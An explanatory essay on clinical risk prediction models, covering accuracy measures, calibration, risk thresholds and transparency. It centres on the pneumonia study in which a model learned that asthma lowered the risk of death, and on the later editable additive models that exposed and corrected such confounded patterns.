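# Intelligible and transparent clinical risk models, and the unintended consequences of machine learning in medicine

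## Clinical risk models and what it means to understand one

A clinical risk model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate the chance of a particular outcome. The outcome may be a future event, such as death during a hospital stay, or a disease the patient may already have. Doctors use the estimates to decide whom to test further, watch closely or treat. *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists the Framingham score for cardiovascular disease, FRAX for fractures and EuroSCORE II for heart surgery among the well-known examples.

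ASTP/ONC, the US government office for health information technology, reported in 2025 that 71% of American acute-care hospitals used predictive models built into their patient record systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. These include models for billing and scheduling, but about nine in ten of the hospitals with any model used one to predict how inpatients would fare. Four in five had models from the company that sold them the record system.

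Since the 1990s, some researchers have argued that people must be able to understand a risk model before a hospital relies on it, because a model can do well on every standard test of accuracy and still contain a pattern that would harm patients. Evaluating this argument requires knowing what those tests measure and what it could mean to understand a model.

### From old records to a score

Developers train a clinical risk model on the records of past patients whose outcomes they know. The records supply the model's inputs, or features, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory results, and its target, the recorded outcome that developers train it to predict. The target can differ from the outcome doctors care about. For example, "death before discharge" leaves out patients who die at home a week later.

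Training searches for the numbers in the formula that best fit those records. A common method gives each patient a penalty equal to minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If a patient died, the penalty is 0.69 when the model had estimated a 50% risk of death and 2.30 when it had estimated 10%. The computer adjusts the numbers to make the total penalty as small as it can. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) note in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* that developers often use this quantity to fit both logistic regression, a simple and old statistical method, and deep neural networks.

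Many risk models, logistic regression among them, work by addition: each fact about the patient adds or subtracts some points. A probability has to stay between 0 and 1 and a sum of points does not, so these models do their adding on another scale, log-odds. The odds of an outcome are its probability p divided by 1 − p, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that. To turn a score s back into a probability, one computes

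p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).

A hypothetical model of the risk of dying in hospital starts every patient at a score of −4.0. Being over 80 adds 1.1 and low blood pressure adds 0.7, so an 85-year-old with low blood pressure scores −2.2. Since e^2.2 is about 9, the probability of death is 1/(1 + 9), or about 10%. If needing a ventilator adds another 2.2, the score rises to 0 and the probability to 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. How much a point changes the probability depends on the starting score. One more point would raise a 10% risk to 23% and a 50% risk to 73%.

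The records reflect both patients' illnesses and the care they received, and training does not separate the two. *Potential Trade-Offs and Unintended Consequences of Artificial Intelligence* (Chen, Beam and colleagues, 2022) cites a finding that the hour of a laboratory test can predict more than its result, since a test at 2 a.m. suggests an emergency. *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice* (Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues, 2025) reports effects of treatment in intensive-care records. The risk of death was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, and dropped sharply at the severest levels, where doctors more often used continuous dialysis. A model that fits such records well will predict a lower risk of death for some patients with the worst kidney function than for patients with moderately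 raised creatinine.

### From a score to an action

A risk score affects care only when an action is attached to it. Usually there is a threshold, and staff act only on patients whose estimated risk reaches it. Khan and Eaton's *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians* summarises a current example, the 2026 American guideline on cholesterol, which uses a model called PREVENT to estimate an adult's risk of a heart attack or stroke over ten years. For most people with a risk below 3%, the guideline gives lifestyle advice. From 3% doctor and patient discuss a statin, from 5% the guideline recommends one, and from 10% it recommends high-intensity treatment.

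The right threshold depends on the harm of acting needlessly and the harm of failing to act. Wynants, van Smeden and colleagues (2019), in *Three myths about risk thresholds for prediction models*, calculate it for ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. They measure harm as the percentage of women who die or become severely ill, and put it at 95% for a missed cancer, 15% for a detected one and 5% for an unneeded operation. Detecting a cancer reduces harm by 80 percentage points. If p is the chance of malignancy, intervening is worthwhile when p × 80 is at least (1 − p) × 5, which holds once p reaches 5/(5 + 80), or about 6%. A clinic with a long waiting list might count needless referrals as more harmful and set a higher threshold.

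A computer cannot find the risk threshold in the training data, and Wynants and colleagues stress that the threshold is not part of the model. With a threshold of 6%, ADNEX flagged 98% of the cancers in their data and correctly left 61% of the benign tumours unflagged. With the same scores but a threshold of 50%, it flagged 76% of the cancers and left 90% of the benign tumours unflagged.

### Measuring whether the scores are any good

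Suppose a hospital runs a model on 1,000 patients, 50 of whom later die, and the software sends an alert whenever the estimated risk reaches 10%.

| | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 | 95 | 135 |
| No alert | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the outcome whom the model flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom it does not flag (855 of 950, or 90%). Positive predictive value is the share of alerts that are correct (40 of 135, or 30%). Negative predictive value is the share of unflagged patients who do not have the outcome (855 of 865, or 99%). A nurse looking at an alert needs the positive predictive value, because sensitivity and specificity are calculated from patients grouped by outcome, which is not yet known when the alert appears.

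If 50 of 1,000 patients die, about seven in ten alerts from a model with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity are false, because the 10% error rate applies to the 950 survivors and the 80% success rate applies to only the 50 who die. If only 10 of the 1,000 died, the model would give 8 true alerts and 99 false ones, a positive predictive value of 7%. If 500 died, it would give 400 true alerts and 50 false ones, a positive predictive value of 89%.

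A shortcut is to divide sensitivity by the false-alarm rate (80% by 10%), which gives a likelihood ratio of 8. An alert multiplies the odds by this ratio, so the table's starting odds of 1 to 19 become 8 to 19, which is again a probability of about 30%.

Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) pooled 53 studies in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*. The AUC, a measure of ranking explained below, ranged from 0.69 to 0.93 and specificity from 91% to 95%, yet only 6% to 17% of positive results were correct. They also calculated how often alerts from a model with a likelihood ratio of 10 would be correct over one year. For suicide, 0.1% of alerts would be correct in the general population, compared with 17% among people discharged after hospital treatment for self-harm. For repeated self-harm in that second group, 66% would be correct. In some published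 studies, about half the sample are cases and half are controls, so a positive predictive value (the share of positive results that are correct) calculated from that sample will be far higher than a clinic could expect.

Van Calster and colleagues report a test of the ADNEX model on 894 women, 434 of whom had cancer. At a threshold of 10%, the model flagged 578 women, and 414 of them had cancer. Although specificity was only 64%, 72% of the alerts were correct because nearly half the women tested had cancer.

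The AUC, or "area under the curve", is calculated without a threshold. Pairing each of the 50 patients who died with each of the 950 who survived gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share of pairs in which the patient who died had the higher score. An AUC of 0.9 would mean that 42,750 pairs were in the right order. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Because the AUC depends only on the ranking, Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX estimate by 100 would not change it, although even a woman who almost certainly had cancer would then fall below the threshold for advanced surgery.

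Such a division would destroy the model's calibration. A model is well calibrated if, among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 have the outcome. In the table above, a well-calibrated model's estimates would average 5% over all 1,000 patients and about 30% over the 135 with alerts. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, compare two British models of cardiovascular risk with nearly equal AUCs, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham. NICE Framingham overestimated risk, so at the usual threshold of 20% it would select 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, compared with 110 for QRISK2.

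A risk threshold makes sense only relative to a particular model's calibration. According to Guideline Central's *AHA GUIDELINES Bundle (free trial)* (2026), estimates from PREVENT are about 40% to 50% lower than those from the American equations it replaced, so a threshold of 3% now selects about as many adults as 5% did.

A model that performs well in the hospital where it was developed may not perform well elsewhere. Internal validation tests a model on patients from the population that supplied its training data. External validation tests it on patients from other places or periods, where the disease may be more or less common, doctors may treat it differently and laboratories may take measurements differently. ADNEX was developed on data from women recruited between 1999 and 2012. In the 894 women recruited from 2015 to 2019, it still ranked patients by risk well, with an AUC of 0.91,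 but it underestimated their risk overall, and there were 23% more cancers than it predicted. Collins and colleagues write that "there is no such thing as a validated prediction model", since each test covers only the patients in it. That leaves much of the checking to the hospitals that use the models. In the ASTP/ONC survey, 82% of them had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated most or all.

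### Three things people mean by transparency

Accuracy figures describe a model from the outside. Calls for "transparency" ask for something more, but people use the word for three different things.

An intelligible model, also called "interpretable" or "glass-box", is one whose structure a person can read without a second model to explain it. The invented score above is intelligible because anyone can see that being over 80 adds 1.1. Weld (2018), in *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence*, proposes testing whether a user can predict how a change in one feature will change the output. Intelligibility comes in degrees. A sum of several hundred terms may be as hard to understand as a neural network, and so may a short sum whose terms have obscure names. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, add that the standard varies with the subject, since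 a short list of inputs is helpful for medical records but of little use for a photograph.

The opposite of an intelligible model is a black box, which Rudin and colleagues define as a formula that is either proprietary or too complicated for any human to understand.

People often seek a post hoc explanation of a black box, which is an account of its output that a separate method produces once the model is built. Typically the method fits a simpler model that imitates the black box. Developers can therefore still use whichever model is most accurate, but as Weld notes, the explanation inherently differs from how the system operates. The danger is clear in a dispute outside medicine over COMPAS, a secret formula that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of COMPAS in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS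 itself depended on race beyond what age and criminal history would account for. Rudin and colleagues call that inference faulty because a feature can matter in the imitation without mattering in the original. They also say that the real role of race in COMPAS remains unclear.

Disclosure means published facts about how developers made and tested a model. Under the 27-item checklist for research papers from Collins and colleagues, researchers should state where and when they collected the data, what treatments the patients received, how they defined the outcome and why they chose it, and how the model performs in key subgroups. They should also supply the full model, or say what restricts access to it. A hospital can learn a good deal from such disclosure about a neural network that nobody can read, including what it was trained to predict.

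A simple model can still be secret. If a company sells a ten-term score but withholds the terms, the score is a black box to its customers, even though a nurse who knew the terms could calculate it by hand. COMPAS may be both needlessly secret and needlessly complex. It can take more than 130 inputs, and Rudin and colleagues report that it seems no more accurate than a small decision tree using a couple of variables. Conversely, a laboratory can publish every number in a neural network without helping readers understand why a given patient scored high.

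Advocates of intelligible models give four main reasons. Doctors and developers can find a dangerous pattern before anyone uses the model, as happened with a pneumonia model in which a history of asthma lowered the estimated risk of death. They can then correct the pattern by changing the term responsible or adding a missing feature. A clinician can check whether the reasons behind a patient's score fit that patient. Patients and regulators can ask why a model gave the answer it did, and hold someone to account when it causes harm.

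## The 1990s pneumonia study and the asthma rule

The pneumonia model that made asthma look protective came from a mid-1990s project in Pittsburgh, where doctors and computer scientists wanted to identify as many pneumonia patients as possible who could safely stay at home. Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) explain in *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* that home treatment would probably cost less and that people with mild pneumonia are usually more comfortable at home. A doctor unsure whether to admit someone could consult a model, and a very low estimated risk of death would count in favour of treatment at home.

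### Eight models and one database

The team used records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals in 1987 and 1988, which a company called MediQual had compiled to compare hospitals' death rates. Clinical experts chose 46 variables that might bear on survival, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and whether the patient had asthma. The aim was to predict death in hospital within 60 days, and about 11% of the patients died. The team picked 9,847 patients at random for training and kept the other 4,352 for testing.

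They then built eight models:

- Logistic regression, the usual method in medical studies, added up points for 20 variables and some combinations of them.
- A rule learner produced if-then rules, such as "if systolic blood pressure is 60 or less, predict death".
- A neural network passed weighted sums of all the inputs through a middle layer of eight units, with about 600 adjustable numbers in total.
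- A nearest-neighbour method found the 400 most similar past patients and took the share who had died.
- A simple Bayesian model combined the findings as if each were independent of the others.
- Two further methods searched for the variables most directly tied to death. One ended up with a nine-variable formula that a doctor could work out on paper.
- A "mixture of experts" split patients among four groups, each with its own chance of survival.

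Overall accuracy would have been a poor guide, since a model that predicted survival for everybody would be correct for about 89% of patients. The team instead had each model select a given share of the test patients as likely survivors, and calculated the error rate as the proportion of those selected who had died. When the share was about 10% (435 people), seven of the eight models included at most two patients who died. The eighth could not select such a small group. At about 30%, every model's error rate was below 1.5%. Between 10% and 60%, all eight error rates were within one percentage point of each other.

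Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues had already described the rule learner in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (1995), using the same patients and the same split. They penalized the program more for calling a patient low-risk who then died than for the opposite mistake. With equal penalties, the program labelled 4,305 of the 4,352 test patients low-risk, and 422 of those died. When they penalized the first mistake 30 times as heavily, it labelled 1,521 low-risk, and 15 died. That met the standard the project's doctors had set, a death rate of about 1% among patients called low-risk.

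### Low risk, given hospital care

Everyone in the database had been in hospital, so a model trained on these records estimates the risk of dying with hospital care. But a doctor deciding whether to admit a patient needs to know the risk of dying if treated at home. Cooper and colleagues therefore explicitly assume that a hospital patient with a very low chance of dying would also have had a very low chance at home. Ambrosino and colleagues list the same assumption as a limitation of their study.

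The team could not check it by sending patients home at random, because some severely ill people would have gone without a hospital bed they needed. Cooper and colleagues call such a trial unethical. They instead suggested a trial in which only some doctors would see a model's estimates, and they planned new models based on a study that included outpatients.

The assumption fails for any group whose death rate is low because of hospital treatment. This is treatment confounding, in which effective past treatment makes a dangerous condition look safe in the data. Asthma appears to have been such a condition. *Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning in Medicine* (Cabitza, Rasoini and Gensini, 2017) gives death rates of 5.4% for the pneumonia patients with asthma and 11.3% for those without. The odds of death were therefore 0.057 (0.054/0.946) with asthma and 0.127 (0.113/0.887) without,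 a ratio of about 0.45. The natural logarithm of 0.45 is about −0.80, so an additive model with no other information would subtract 0.80 from the log-odds of death for patients with asthma.

Such a term could easily change a decision. If a patient's other findings put the risk of death at 2%, multiplying the odds by 0.45 for asthma lowers the estimate to 0.9%. A hospital that sent home everyone below 1% would send this patient home because of the asthma.

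Patients with a dangerous condition can end up with a lower death rate than patients without it. As an invented example, suppose doctors put 90% of patients with asthma into intensive care but only 12% of the others.

| | Deaths in intensive care | Deaths on an ordinary ward | All deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 36 of 900 (4%) | 18 of 100 (18%) | 54 of 1,000 (5.4%) |
| No asthma | 3 of 120 (2.5%) | 110 of 880 (12.5%) | 113 of 1,000 (11.3%) |

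Patients with asthma die more often than other patients in both settings, but less often overall because most of them get the more effective care. If a hospital took the 5.4% to mean they were at low risk and stopped giving them intensive care, and they then died at the ward's rate of 18%, 180 of every 1,000 would die instead of 54. The rate might be even higher at home.

Testing the model on held-out patients would not expose the problem. The 4,352 test patients came from the same hospitals and received the same sort of care, so those with asthma died less often too, and a term that lowered their predicted risk would make the predictions more accurate. *From algorithms to action* (2022) makes the general point that such a model takes past treatment decisions as given. Its accuracy therefore does not show what will happen once doctors use it to make different decisions.

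### The rule, and the decision against the neural network

Rich Caruana, a member of the team, has described the discovery several times. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the rule learner produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* (Caruana, 2017) adds that the team asked the doctors about the rule at the next project meeting. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but thought the pattern was probably real. Patients with asthma probably sought help sooner because they paid more attention to their breathing, and probably went straight into hospital, possibly into intensive care.

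That explanation is plausible, but it was an informed guess. The 2015 paper states more firmly that these patients usually went directly to intensive care, and Cabitza and colleagues repeat this. Neither gives a count, and intensive care is not among the 46 variables. Direct admission to intensive care may also not be the whole explanation. *Association between comorbid asthma and prognosis of critically ill patients* covers 2,469 intensive care patients with severe sepsis. Of the 125 with stable asthma, 21.6% died within 28 days, compared with 34.4% of those without asthma. The asthma group was small, and these are unadjusted rates for a different illness, but unequal access to intensive care cannot explain the difference.

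The team had hoped to run a clinical trial, and the neural network was a strong candidate because it was the most accurate model. Caruana and colleagues say the team rejected it as too risky. The team reasoned that if the rule learner had picked up the asthma pattern, the network had surely picked it up too. They could have dealt with asthma, but they worried that the network might contain similar patterns that nobody knew about. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also got aggressive treatment, the network might rate them low-risk and recommend against admitting them. The team decided to go ahead only with models it could read, such as logistic regression.

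No hospital used the dangerous model, though retellings often leave the impression that one did. The team did not use the neural network on patients, and there is no record of the asthma rule harming anyone. Retellings also get smaller details wrong. For example, *Ten Quick Tips for Deep Learning in Biology* (2021) describes the patients as admitted to an intensive care unit, when they were pneumonia patients admitted to hospital.

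The asthma rule does not appear in any of the project's three papers from 1995, 1997 and 2005. The first two include asthma only as one of the variables. The third, *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, Abraham and colleagues, 2005), covers a second group of patients. It also lists asthma as an available variable, but neither its final rules nor its logistic regression uses asthma as a separate input. The asthma rule therefore probably came from the 14,199 inpatients.

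So the account of the discovery, and of its part in the decision, rests on what Caruana and co-authors wrote some twenty years later. The pattern itself is better supported, because a readable additive model fitted to the same records in 2015 found it again. The worry about black boxes also has some support from the time, since Cooper and colleagues wrote in 1997 that it is hard to inspect a trained neural network or to add medical knowledge that the data lack. The 2005 paper, which Caruana co-wrote, instead presents a neural network as the best model and estimates that following its advice could save about $1.5 billion a year in the United States. The paper describes this estimate as preliminary and calls for further validation, but it does not mention the danger of hidden patterns.

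### How much accuracy did the team give up?

The 1997 and 2015 papers seem to conflict on how much better the neural network was than logistic regression, and so on how much accuracy was lost by rejecting it. In 1997 all eight models had error rates within one percentage point of each other. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues wrote that the network had beaten logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77, and by about 0.02 on the other. The wide margin matches the results published in 2005, which come from different patients and a different prediction target.

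| | 1997 paper | 2005 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 14,199 inpatients, 1987–88 | 2,287 inpatients and outpatients, 1991–94 |
| Target | Death in hospital within 60 days | Death within 30 days, a severe complication, or intensive care for certain emergencies |
| Main measure | Deaths among predicted survivors | AUC |
| Neural network and logistic regression | Within one percentage point | 0.863 and 0.774 |

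*Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) conflates death with bad outcomes in general when it gives 0.86 as the network's AUC for predicting mortality. Most of the bad outcomes in the 2005 test set did not involve a death.

The 0.09 gap in the 2005 paper also overstates the network's advantage over logistic regression. Logistic regression scored 0.774 when trained on all 1,601 training patients, but 0.828 when trained on only 1,200. More data should not make a model that much worse, and Cooper and colleagues suggest that their method of choosing variables may have caused the drop. The network's lead over the higher score is 0.035. The rule learner, whose rules people could read, scored 0.851. The difference between its score and the network's was not statistically significant.

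The models' error rates on the 14,199 inpatients were within one percentage point of each other, but the rates were only a few per cent at most, so the relative differences were larger than that suggests. When the team repeated the test on fresh random splits and had each model predict survival for 30% of patients, 0.9% of the patients the neural network selected had died, compared with 1.5% of those the nearest-neighbour method selected. The team did not repeat the test for logistic regression, but its error rates on the original split did not differ significantly from any other model's. Cooper and colleagues calculated that detecting a difference between logistic regression and another model would typically take hundreds of thousands of test patients. The team probably gave up very little by preferring logistic regression for the original purpose of choosing whom to send home.

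### Was the black box the problem?

Caruana and colleagues report that logistic regression also learned that asthma lowers risk. Because the model was readable, someone could see the negative weight and change it to zero or a positive number.

The same paper lists three possible ways to fix the neural network: retrain it without the asthma patients, remove asthma from the inputs, or record the asthma patients as if they had died. The paper acknowledges that the third would confuse intensive treatment with death. Caruana later came to think that removing the input does not work either, and the slides for Caruana (2017), *Interactive Machine Learning via Transparent Modeling*, advise developers to keep suspect features in the model. One likely reason is that the records also include wheezing and chronic lung disease, which could carry part of the same pattern in a form that is harder to spot.

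Later evidence supports the team's concern about patterns nobody knew about. Caruana says the additive model showed that a history of chest pain or heart disease, like asthma, lowered the predicted risk, probably for similar reasons. The rule learner was readable, but it had missed both patterns, so reading it would not have revealed them. These findings strengthen the case for caution about the network, but they also show the limits of using one model to check another.

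It is an inference that the neural network had learned any of these patterns, and none of these papers reports a direct check. The team could have changed asthma from "no" to "yes" in a patient's record and seen whether the estimated risk fell. Doing this for each of the 46 variables is easy, but a network can also respond to combinations, and 46 variables make 1,035 pairs and 15,180 triples. Probing works well for a pattern that somebody already suspects, but the team was concerned about patterns that nobody suspected.

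Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023) raise a more basic objection in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?* They argue that the problem was what the model predicted, not that it was a black box. It reasonably estimated how likely patients were to survive with usual hospital care, but its users wanted to know how likely they were to survive if sent home. The original researchers had stated their assumption that the two probabilities would be similar. Lasko and colleagues think later writers overlooked this and blamed machine learning for missing context, which is how Cabitza and colleagues present the case. Lasko and colleagues also criticise the 2015 paper for proposing to adjust the asthma term when the whole model rested on a false assumption.

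Others have reached much the same diagnosis. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* identifies the right target as the risk of death if all patients received the same quality of care. *The risks of risk assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2024) proposes predicting what would happen to a patient under each treatment the doctor is considering. Adding past treatment to the model's inputs will not usually achieve this. The paper describes a New Zealand model of cardiovascular risk that gives one woman an 11% risk if she takes blood-pressure medication and 8% if she does not. The likely reason is that doctors prescribe the medication to people who are already at higher risk, and the difference is not a reason for her to stop taking it.

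Caruana accepts much of this. In his 2017 slides, he attributes the fault to the data rather than the learning algorithm, and notes that an insurer forecasting deaths under existing care could use the asthma pattern as it stands. The defence of readable models is practical, since researchers cannot ethically collect the ideal data and must use records shaped by past treatment. Cooper and colleagues had written down their assumption, but could not tell from it which patients would violate it. A readable rule showed them, and Lasko and colleagues agree that this demonstrates the value of interpretable models.

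The objection still applies to repairing the model. In the invented table, a model fitted to the totals subtracts 0.80 for asthma. On the ordinary ward, the odds of death are about 1.5 times as high for patients with asthma, so the right term would be about +0.43. Setting the weight to zero would still understate the danger. An editor who could see only the totals would know that −0.80 was wrong for deciding on admission, but would have to get the right number from another source.

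## The pneumonia data again in 2015: a model that can be read and edited

In 2015 Caruana and colleagues reanalyzed the data on the 14,199 pneumonia inpatients with a newer kind of model. The 1990s team had chosen models it could read over a neural network that was probably a little more accurate. Caruana and colleagues wanted a readable model without losing accuracy. They kept the original split into training and test patients so that they could compare their results with the earlier study's.

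### One curve per feature

Logistic regression gives each feature a single weight, so every extra year of age adds the same number of points unless someone first divides age into ranges by hand. A generalized additive model, or GAM, replaces the weight with a curve. If p is the chance of death and x1 to xn are the patient's features, then

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + fn(xn).

Every patient's score starts at the constant β0, and f1(x1) is the number of points on the first curve at that patient's value. Anyone with printouts of the curves could score a patient by reading the points off each one and adding them to β0. Caruana credits the method to Hastie and Tibshirani, who developed it at Stanford in the late 1980s.

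A GAM cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together. If cancer raises the risk much more for young patients than for old ones, no sum of an age curve and a cancer curve will reproduce that. The GA2M adds a few terms for pairs of features:

log(p / (1 − p)) = β0 + Σ fj(xj) + Σ fij(xi, xj).

Each pair term is a grid of scores that can be printed as a heat map. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013) introduced the GA2M in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions* and argued that a model stays intelligible if people can look at a picture of every term.

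### How training draws the curves

The curves come from very small decision trees. A decision tree sorts patients with yes-or-no questions and gives a number to each of the resulting groups, known as leaves. Lou, Caruana and Gehrke (2012) compared several ways of fitting GAMs in *Intelligible Models for Classification and Regression*, and got the best results from trees with only two to four leaves. An ordinary tree may ask about age and then about blood pressure. In a GAM each tree may ask about only one feature, so it cannot learn anything that depends on a combination. Training then runs as follows:

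1. The program sorts each continuous measurement into bins with roughly equal numbers of patients. Every curve starts flat at zero.
2. The program takes one feature, such as age, and calculates each patient's residual, which is the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival) minus the current estimated probability. A patient who died after an estimate of 10% has a residual of 0.9, and a survivor with the same estimate has −0.1.
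3. It fits a small tree to the residuals using age alone, and adds part of the tree's output to the age curve.
4. It recalculates the residuals and does the same for the next feature. After the last feature it returns to the first, and it stops when predictions for held-out patients no longer improve.

Suppose every patient starts with a predicted 10% risk of death and the first tree splits them at age 70. If 15% of the older group died, their average residual is +0.05. Dividing by p(1 − p), which is 0.09 here, gives a step of about +0.56 in log-odds. The program might add a hundredth of that to the age curve above 70. Later trees split at other ages, and their small steps add up to a detailed curve.

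*InterpretML* (2019) describes an open-source version of the method called the explainable boosting machine (EBM). It trains on one feature at a time, in rotation, and takes very small steps so that the order of the features does not matter. The rotation also spreads the effect of a pattern across correlated features, whereas a program that always chose the most useful feature would attribute most of the effect to one of them.

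Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 100 random samples of the training patients and averaged the resulting curves, a technique called bagging. Averaging makes the curves less sensitive to chance variation in the data, and the spread of the 100 versions gives an error bar at each point. The researchers called these "pseudo-errorbars" and drew them wide because bagging is known to understate the uncertainty.

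The 46 features make 1,035 possible pairs, too many for anyone to read. The program therefore finishes the single-feature curves, freezes them, and looks for pairs that help explain the residuals. A method called FAST splits each feature of a pair in two, for example age at 60 and cancer into yes and no, which makes four groups. It uses the average residual in each group as the prediction for that group and measures how much this reduces the squared error. It tries every position for the splits and takes the largest reduction as the pair's score. If the effects of two features simply add up, the curves have already captured them and the pair scores poorly.

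Lou and colleagues tested FAST on artificial data with 11 true pairs. It ranked ten at the top in about ten seconds, while another method found all 11 but took almost a week. Correlated features can produce false pairs, although in their tests the weight on a false pair shrank as training continued. For the pneumonia data, Caruana and colleagues used cross-validation, which repeatedly holds out part of the training set, to decide how many pairs to keep. They kept ten, which gave a model of 56 terms.

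The last step, centring, subtracts each curve's average score over the training patients and adds that average to the constant. *Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) defines the same correction for each tree. Suppose one patient in ten has asthma, and the asthma term starts at −0.44 for patients with asthma and 0 for everyone else. The average is −0.044, so after centring the term is about −0.40 with asthma and +0.04 without, and the constant falls by 0.04, which leaves every patient's total unchanged.

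An editor can now delete the asthma term without changing the average score. The average probability can still move a little, because log-odds convert to probability along a curve. For example, two patients with scores of −1.2 and −3.2 have risks of 23% and 4%, an average of 13.5%, while two patients who both score −2.2 have the same average score but a risk of 10% each. The shift matters only for terms with large scores.

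### A small gain in accuracy

| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forests (many large trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (trees built in sequence) | 0.849 |
| GAM | 0.854 |
| GA2M | 0.858 |

The gap between the best and worst models is under 0.015, or one or two more correctly ordered pairs in every 100. In *How Interpretable and Trustworthy are GAMs?* (2021), Chang, Tan and colleagues trained models on five random splits of the same records. The EBM, without pair terms, averaged 0.853, random forests 0.845 and logistic regression 0.837, with standard deviations of 0.005 to 0.006. The EBM's lead over logistic regression is probably real, but its lead over random forests is not much larger than the variation between splits.

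Most of the GA2M's gain over logistic regression seems to come from the detail in its curves. The logistic regression used ranges that medical experts had drawn up in the 1990s, such as ages 18–39, 40–54 and 55–63. When Caruana and colleagues trained a GA2M on those ranges instead of the exact values, its AUC fell by about 0.01. The ten pair terms added only 0.003 to the AUC.

The 2015 comparison did not include a new neural network, but the paper reports that the old network outperformed logistic regression on these patients by about 0.02, close to the GA2M's margin. On this dataset, at least, the readable model seems to have lost little or no accuracy.

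### What the curves showed

The age curve is nearly flat at −0.27 up to age 50. It rises slowly until 66 and then faster, crossing zero at about 70. It reaches +0.20 at 82 and +0.35 at 86, then levels off. Ignoring pair terms, an 86-year-old scores 0.62 more than an otherwise identical 45-year-old, so the odds of death are about 1.9 times as high.

The curve has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that retirement might explain the first, since many patients would have stopped work at about 65, and their activity, insurance and readiness to see a doctor may have changed. They suggest that the second may occur because doctors treat people over 85 differently, but warn that the error bars are wide at that age and the jump may not be real. The curve drops again after 100, which they think is probably noise because so few patients were that old.

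The asthma term lowered the predicted risk, as it had in the 1990s, and so did the terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues would also remove or edit the latter two terms if further investigation confirmed that treatment caused the lower risk.

Many other curves agreed with medical knowledge. A fever above 41.5°C added at least one point, and very low diastolic blood pressure could add about as much. Each point multiplies the odds of death by 2.7.

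Two curves revealed a problem with how the data had been recorded. One was for blood urea nitrogen, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys work poorly. Most patients had a value of 0, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The curve was low at 0, probably because doctors tended not to order the test for patients who looked well.

Heart rate was recorded as 0 for 91% of patients, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120, a range that includes every normal rate. The curve still has values in that range, but no patient data support them. If a hospital entered a real heart rate of 80 from a monitor, the score would come from this part of the curve. The AUC does not reflect this problem because the test patients' records used the same coding.

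### Scoring one patient and editing the asthma term

Consider an invented 45-year-old with asthma and no urea test. The age score is the published one and the other numbers are made up.

| | As trained | Asthma set to zero | Asthma reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | −2.20 | −2.20 | −2.20 |
| Age 45 | −0.27 | −0.27 | −0.27 |
| Asthma | −0.40 | 0 | +0.40 |
| Urea not measured | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
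| The other 53 terms | −0.83 | −0.83 | −0.83 |
| Total score | −4.00 | −3.60 | −3.20 |
| Risk of death | 1.8% | 2.7% | 3.9% |

If the hospital treated patients at home when their risk was below 2%, the original model's estimate would support sending this patient home, while the estimate from either edited version would support admission. The old records cannot show which edit is better. Editing the model also would not improve its score on those records, because the edited model would appear to overestimate the risk of patients with asthma.

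*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes GAM Changer, a tool for making such edits. Without writing code, a doctor can select part of a curve and flatten it, smooth it, force it to rise steadily or delete it. The tool immediately recalculates accuracy for all patients, for those the edit affects, or for a chosen subgroup. It also logs every change and can undo it.

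Working with a physician, the team used GAM Changer to edit a pneumonia model. They removed the effect of asthma, smoothed the rise between ages 81 and 87, and raised the scores of the oldest patients to match those of slightly younger ones. The last edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients loaded into the tool. It produced two more false positives and lowered overall accuracy by 0.0004. The small drop offers only limited reassurance, because a harmful edit affecting 28 people would also barely change overall accuracy. The tool also showed that women were overrepresented among the patients affected, as one would expect at that age.

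A second model used the records of 26,564 children to predict whether doctors would treat a child for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The predicted risk dipped between 103 and 104°F (about 39.4 to 40°C), perhaps because doctors were waiting to see whether medicine would bring the fever down. The physician flattened the dip and raised the scores for very low blood pressure. Many such readings are probably errors, but a false alarm seemed better than a missed case of sepsis. In 2022 the team planned to adapt the edited model for use in a large hospital.

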